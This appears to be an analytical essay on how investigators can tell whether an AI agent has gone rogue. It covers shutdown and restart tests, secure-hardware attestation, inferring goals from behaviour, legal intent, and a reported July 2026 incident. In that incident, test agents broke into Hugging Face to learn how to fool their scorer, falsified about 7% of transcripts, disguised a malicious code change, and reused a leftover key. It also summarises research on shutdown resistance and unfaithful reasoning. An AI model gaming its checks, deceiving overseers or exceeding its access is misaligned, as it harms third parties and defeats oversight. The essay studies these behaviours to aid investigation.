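An operator is more likely to notice a suspension at noon than one at three in the morning, when they may be asleep, but a noon suspension will also cost an innocent shop more sales. The host could start with ten minutes at noon and extend the suspension only if nobody objects.

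If the customer calls to complain, someone at least noticed the failure and may have been watching the agent. If the customer also logs in and repairs the connection, someone can also act on the agent. No reaction is ambiguous, because the customer may be on holiday or may not mind losing the service for a day.

The agent may also stop for an unrelated reason during the test. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including a large share of two batches that had started at different times. METR's investigators had more than a thousand of OpenAI's transcripts and still did not know why. A host that sees an agent's activity stop should restore the resource and check that the agent resumes before concluding that the suspension stopped it.

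### When an agent comes back

If an agent starts again after someone has shut it down, observers may take this for resistance. Most such returns have duller causes.

| What restarted the agent | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A restart rule on the machine | It returns after the same short delay every time |
| A scheduled job | It returns at a fixed hour, whenever the shutdown happened |
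| A backup or standby server | Old data reappears; the operator's recovery plan describes the switch |
| A person | An administrator logged in, or someone changed the software, just beforehand |
| The agent itself | Its own commands caused the return, and no person or existing rule had asked for it |

Restart rules are common because operators want their software to start again after a power cut. Nous Research, an AI company, publishes Hermes Agent, a program with a command that installs its messaging gateway as a system service. The operating system can start such a service whenever the machine boots, so a provider that rebooted the server might find the agent running again within a minute.

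Human attackers also build systems that return after being removed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents automatically rebuilt and redeployed the group's hacking tools whenever security products detected them. A victim who removed a tool could have seen an altered version arrive without anyone intervening. But people had designed the workflow to do this, and stepped in mainly to refine it.

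The return of OpenAI's message board in July also had an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had restarted its tests, which launched new agents. Then on 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An outsider might have mistaken these separate groups of agents for a single intruder that survived every attempt to remove it.

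Laboratory tests can exclude most of these alternatives because the researchers control the machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The review accepts that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. An investigator can reasonably consider resistance when a server comes back, but these experiments don't make it the most likely reason.

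A host could briefly suspend the agent twice, once with a warning and once without. It would post the warning somewhere the agent reads and its operator probably doesn't, such as a status file on the server. A restart rule would respond the same way both times because it doesn't read warnings. If the agent prepared only before the announced suspension, and did so again when the host repeated the test, something had probably read the warning. The test is unsafe with an agent that might do damage between the warning and the suspension.

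To confirm that the agent was responsible, an investigator would need the model vendor's log, which would show whether the model received the warning and what it proposed to do next. The investigator should compare that log with the host's records where possible. METR found that agents in the July incident had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. Even if both records show that the agent restarted itself, that would not establish its motive, because its operator may have told it to keep the service running no matter what.

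### The dispute over the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest, but this estimate is much disputed.

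Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and number of requests and on patterns of activity. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

A person can't type several requests per second. But the request rate doesn't show how much work people did elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how they used Claude. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results. If they used other tools to do this, Anthropic's logs would not include that work.

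The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the AI did about 96% of this work, but the person decided to go ahead. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and settled which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If Anthropic's account is right, people controlled the operation at every important stage, even though the agent did most of the work.

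Outside experts were divided about the estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described a "hybrid model" under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because linking the stages of a complex attack without human checks was still difficult. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

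Other critics complained that they could not check anything. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist, writing as djnn, who pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical details that normally help other organisations find the same intruder. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included such details in a report on another group that it believed was using language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic.

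The complaint about missing details is fair, but publishing them would not have shown how autonomous the agent was. Victims could have used the details to confirm the break-ins from their own records. Those records would show which commands reached their machines, but not whether a person had approved them. Only Anthropic had the logs of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and it did not know what else they had done.

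Later events have weakened Mitrokotsa's argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents linked all the stages of an attack on Hugging Face without human direction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the methods it had described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, though people still chose targets and reviewed the stolen data. These events show that an operation like the one Anthropic described is possible, but how people and AI divided the work in September 2025 remains Anthropic's estimate.

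OpenAI's handling of the July incident suggests a better way to resolve such disputes. It let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher work on its premises for six days and study about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. Although the arrangement was not fully independent, it let outsiders check the agents' behaviour against OpenAI's records, whereas Anthropic's critics had no comparable access.

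### Agents sealed in secure hardware

An operator can also try to prove that nobody, including the operator, holds an agent's passwords. This requires a trusted execution environment, a form of confidential computing that also stops the machine's administrator from altering the program. The processor can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

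Nous Research and a group called Teleport built such an agent in 2024 as a social experiment. They called it TEE_HEE and compared it to a pet rock that they were setting free. Nous Research's list of releases dates it to 29 October. In Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the developers explain that on ordinary AI accounts on social media, a person with the password can write posts and pass them off as the agent's. They wanted to prove that nobody could do this to theirs, on what was then still widely called Twitter:

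1. The developers gave the sealed program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one that it had generated inside the sealed environment.
2. It changed the password of a Twitter account in the same way, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an attestation containing the name of the Twitter account.
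4. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

Besides the account name, the attestation held a fingerprint of the software and its starting settings, information about whether the hardware's built-in software was up to date, and a signature traceable to Intel, the chip's manufacturer. The developers published the code so that anyone could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation. The code changed the passwords before it produced an attestation with the account's name, so a matching fingerprint in that attestation showed that the developers had been locked out.

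This is much stronger evidence than a promise to forget a password. It still depends on a careful reader having checked the code for hidden ways in, and on nobody having defeated the chip's protection. It also proved less about control than the word "free" suggests:

- **Stopping it.** The developers could not log in to the machine, but they acknowledged that they could unplug it. Twitter could also have closed the account.
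- **Steering it.** The language model ran outside the sealed environment, and the developers trusted OpenRouter, the reseller, to run it faithfully. Someone who altered the model's replies could have changed the posts without knowing any password.
- **Instructing it.** The developers had written the program before sealing it, so the agent could have been doing exactly what they wanted.
- **Getting the passwords back.** After seven days, the program released them to the developers. From then on, the original attestation no longer showed that nobody held them.

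*AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a method for attesting that a particular model produced a particular output. Sealed hardware cannot show this if it runs only the agent's program. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity documents while running a compromised model. It argues that even with verified hardware, whoever relies on the agent also needs evidence of what it can do.

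An outsider can't conclude anything from the lack of such an attestation, because hardly any operators have a reason to obtain one. Nous Research therefore went too far in the other direction when it declared that an agent without one is "just a sophisticated puppet". The bicycle shop's agent has no attestation, and if everyone who knew its password had died, nobody would control it. A valid, current attestation helps an investigator, who can stop looking for a person with the password and ask the host to switch off the machine.

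## Inferring the agent's goals and the owner's intentions

Some definitions of a rogue agent depend on whether the agent's goals conflict with its owner's intentions. An agent may still be doing what its developers wanted even if nobody holds its passwords, and a closely supervised agent may be working against its supervisor. To apply these definitions, an observer has to infer both the goals and the intentions, mainly from behaviour.

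### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent can buy inner tubes from supplier A for $3 or supplier B for $5, and it buys from A. The obvious explanation is that it wants to save money and chooses well, but the purchase also fits an agent that wants to waste money and always picks the worst way to do it. Any explanation combines a goal with a planning method that turns the goal into actions, and the observer sees only the actions.

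Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation cannot solve this problem. They write R for the goal (a score for each possible action), p for the planning method and π for the policy, which is what the agent does in every possible situation. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. For any planning method p there is an opposite method, −p, which treats a goal R exactly as p would treat the reverse goal, −R. It follows that

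(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Therefore, for every explanation that fits the agent's behavior, another that gives the agent the opposite goal fits equally well. Even an observer who knew everything the agent would ever do could not tell which goal it has. This is a stricter limit than the verifiability test, which concerns gaps in an observer's records.

Preferring the simpler explanation does little to rule out the twin, which takes only two extra minus signs to write down. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as one that gives the agent no goal and a planning method that just lists what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complicated than these, because people's mistakes and biases take so much detail to describe.

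The alternative explanation can also assume that the agent plans sensibly. In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe from her cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he is ahead. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either.

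### What narrows the possibilities

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One is that an agent skilled at many things is not perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

Once an observer accepts assumptions like these, watching the agent in varied situations helps a great deal. Suppose supplier A raises its price to $6:

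| Price at A and B | Wants to save, plans well | Wants to waste, plans perfectly badly | Prefers supplier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $5 | Buys from A | Buys from A | Buys from A |
| $6 and $5 | Buys from B | Buys from B | Buys from A |

If the agent switches to B, the observer can rule out a simple loyalty to A, but needs the background assumption to rule out the hopeless spendthrift, who would switch too. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice an observer could learn what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they point out that this already relies on many assumptions about people.

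This reply works well for a price-comparison agent, whose possible goals are few and familiar. It is weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a company, because investigators have long experience of human intruders, who usually want money, secrets or attention, but much less of AI agents. In July 2026, Hugging Face assumed, as is normal, that someone had set out to attack it.

### Three accounts of the July agents' motive

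To outside observers, the agents looked like a hostile attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had been "hyperfocused" on solving the ExploitGym test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. Within days, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated the explanation that the agents wanted to steal test solutions.

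That explanation was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported in August that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. In the test, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. According to METR, the agents found a method of working out any task's flag within four hours. They then worried that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts, detect the cheating and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

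The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. This is a real case of the poker problem. An observer who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have concluded that they wanted something other than a good score. The observer would have to know about the agents' false belief to see that their behaviour fits the goal of passing the test.

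Even one of the investigators was initially wrong about the agents' motive. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find agents stealing answer keys. She changed her mind after reading material that no outsider had seen.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts during their six days at OpenAI, and they also had a copy of the agents' message board. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

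To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could express more than one motive.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
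| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the most common motives, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. When the AI readers had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says these two were often hard to separate and it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The 60% is therefore a rough estimate, though the finding that most agents cared about the scorer is fairly secure.

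The attack also had no single agent behind it whose goal an investigator could discover. Some agents refused to join. OpenAI reports that one called the others' activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't". Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. One agent with a large remaining budget decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational.

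METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. It estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the transcripts were so long that people could read only selected parts, and the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR stood by its main conclusions but said it understood this incident less well than simpler ones.

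The investigators' findings changed because they had extra time. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't discover the false commands in about 7% of the transcripts until their third visit, the day before their last. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications they found were obvious, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find.

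### Objections to the limits on the investigation

Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised the terms of METR's investigation. The investigators concentrated on one week, although the trouble had begun in May and continued after 13 July. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. One commenter wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

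METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI twice let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate, and the report contains plenty that embarrasses the company. But METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

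The most serious limitation for inferring goals is that the investigators could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read what the agents had done, but they could not test how the model would behave in different circumstances. For example, they could not tell it that nobody would read its transcript and see whether it stopped pursuing Hugging Face. If it had stopped, that would have been much better evidence for METR's explanation than quotations.

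An outsider has no access to the agent's reasoning or its model. Hugging Face could still draw some conclusions, because the only customer content it found the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. That choice makes an ordinary thief a less likely explanation, but a criminal who wanted to sell the test's solutions, or a rival laboratory that wanted to cheat, might have taken the same files. Outsiders can therefore judge which goals better fit an agent's choices, but they should state the alternatives and the assumptions behind their ranking.

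### What an agent says about itself

How much an observer should trust an agent's messages about what it is doing depends on who the agent was writing to.

An agent's statements to outsiders are the easiest evidence of its goals to collect and the least reliable. One of the July agents proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics", which would be a harmless test of the company's automated systems. Other agents have been wrong about themselves without any sign of deceit, as Tencent's agents probably were when they called themselves Claude.

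Messages between agents are more informative, because the agents did not write them for investigators. Outsiders could read such messages on the German wiki. But in July, agents also used messages to pressure one another, so an agent that called a task urgent may only have wanted help.

Observers can come closest to seeing how an agent plans by reading its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Armstrong and Mindermann note that seeing the procedure an agent follows could reveal its preferences when its actions don't, provided the terms in the procedure mean what they seem to mean. The same condition applies to a model's written reasoning, which is also text the model produced and may leave out things that influenced the model.

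In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39%. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about its plans.

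These results are less damaging for long, complicated activity. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it could hardly break into a company without written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require such reasoning.

The July incident supports this. METR looked for agents that had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although at least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of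 behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something new.

An agent's reasoning can be candid and still misstate why it acted. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Those may be its actual reasons for continuing, or they may be an excuse for a habit. OpenAI found that probing the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. A table of expressed motives cannot show whether the agents acted for those reasons or out of such habits.

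### Four histories behind the same traces

The owner's intentions raise the same difficulty. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent starts using a leaked password to read a supplier's private price list. The supplier's logs would be the same in each of these cases:

| History | What happened | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The freelancer set up reasonable limits, and the agent found an unexpected way round them | The agent's instructions and settings |
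| Neglect | The freelancer saw warnings and ignored them | Alerts, and messages about them |
| Deliberate release | The freelancer told the agent to get the prices by any means | The agent's instructions |
| Later abandonment | The freelancer supervised the agent for a year, then stopped | Old logins and changes, followed by a long gap |

All these records are private. They can also fit more than one account of what happened, since an operator may give careful instructions and then ignore the warnings.

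OpenAI's case looks like a mixture of accident and neglect. METR reports that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness and that they would fail if they used another approach. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not order the attack, although Forlini points out that the company has not published the exact prompt. There is also considerable evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests and left out protections that it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident, and agents stuck on those 198 did most of the damage.

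Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI or from people it invited in. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown whether OpenAI had forbidden the attack, failed to prevent it or wanted it.

### How the law deals with intention

Courts often have to judge intentions they cannot see. Discussing the July incident in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that hacking a website is not enough for a crime, because the hacker must do it "knowingly". The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An operator whose agent does this unexpectedly may not have committed the crime, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a legal person.

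Juries infer intention from conduct such as preparing, hiding evidence or profiting. They may conclude that someone intended the ordinary results of an action, but in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not instruct them to presume it. Jurors' reasoning resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reply because it relies on shared assumptions about how people behave. Those assumptions are safer to apply to the owner, who is human, than to the agent.

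A victim can also improve the evidence by notifying the owner. If the supplier writes to the freelancer about the leaked password and the agent keeps using it for another month, the freelancer can no longer claim ignorance, provided the letter arrived. The supplier still won't know what the freelancer originally intended, but may not need to. American courts can also treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

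Negligence avoids the question of intention by asking whether someone took reasonable care. In 1947, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that reading the agent's log every week would cost the freelancer $600 a year and would prevent a $40,000 loss. If the chance of that loss is 1% a year, the expected loss is $400 and skipping the check is not negligent by this formula. If a warning raises the chance to 2%, the expected loss is $800 and it is. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why earlier alerts matter so much.

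A victim usually needs the owner's records to prove what precautions the owner took. Sometimes a court infers carelessness from the accident itself, as an English court did in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. This inference works because barrels seldom fall from warehouses if people handle them properly. Nobody yet has enough experience of AI agents to say confidently that they seldom commit break-ins if their owners take proper care.

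Strict liability goes further and makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. The traditional example is the keeper of a wild animal. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A narrower California rule, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously.

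Under negligence or strict liability, a court can award damages without determining the agent's goals. The victim still has to identify the responsible person and show that the agent caused the loss.

### Observable stand-ins for goals

Definitions of rogue behaviour can take a similar shortcut by replacing goals with observable conduct. Sourbut's classification, for example, counts break-ins and escapes regardless of why they happened.

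| Stand-in | Who can usually observe it | What it misses | What it may catch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without permission | The owner of the system | Harm that an agent does within its permissions | A security test that the owner's staff have forgotten about |
| False statements to the operator | The operator | Silence, and misleading statements that are literally true | Honest errors |
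| Getting round a block | Whoever set up the block | An agent that nobody has tried to block | A customer whose internet address changes |
| Collecting access that the task doesn't need | Someone who knows the task | An agent whose task already gives it wide access | A badly written program |

Access without permission is the best of these for an outside observer. Hugging Face could establish it from its own records, and the finding would have been the same under all three accounts of the agents' motive. But this test would miss Snyk's fictional Indexer, which pushed security advisories down the rankings without exceeding its permissions. Human intruders also gain access without permission, so an observer must separately show that an AI agent was responsible.

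False statements to the operator are closer to what people fear about rogue agents, but outsiders seldom see them. Operators may not recognise them either, as METR nearly missed the falsified transcripts. The criterion also overlooks agents that never mention a break-in, because they have told no lie. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the attack and found between three and six, none of which did so.

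Hugging Face was well placed to see agents getting around a block. It rejected some of them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, and they looked for other routes. Repeated attempts by the same account through different addresses would be suspicious, though a human attacker or a simple script could also make them. Outside observers would find it harder to judge whether an agent has collected more access than it needs, because they don't know its task.

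The main drawback of using stand-ins is that they are little help in predicting what an agent will do next. An intruder after money may return with a ransom demand, whereas one looking for a test's scoring code may leave when it finds nothing. A defender could test for this by planting two decoys, one resembling the scoring code and one resembling customers' payment records, and watching which the agent opens. The result might still be unclear, because two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials generally, and many of those might have opened both.

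Stand-ins also fail to distinguish some kinds of conduct that call for different responses. The July agents falsified records to deceive an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed concerned about people. Cotra warns that they could easily have put the same effort into deceiving human investigators. The false entries in the transcripts might have looked the same, but they would have been much more dangerous to anyone relying on the transcripts.
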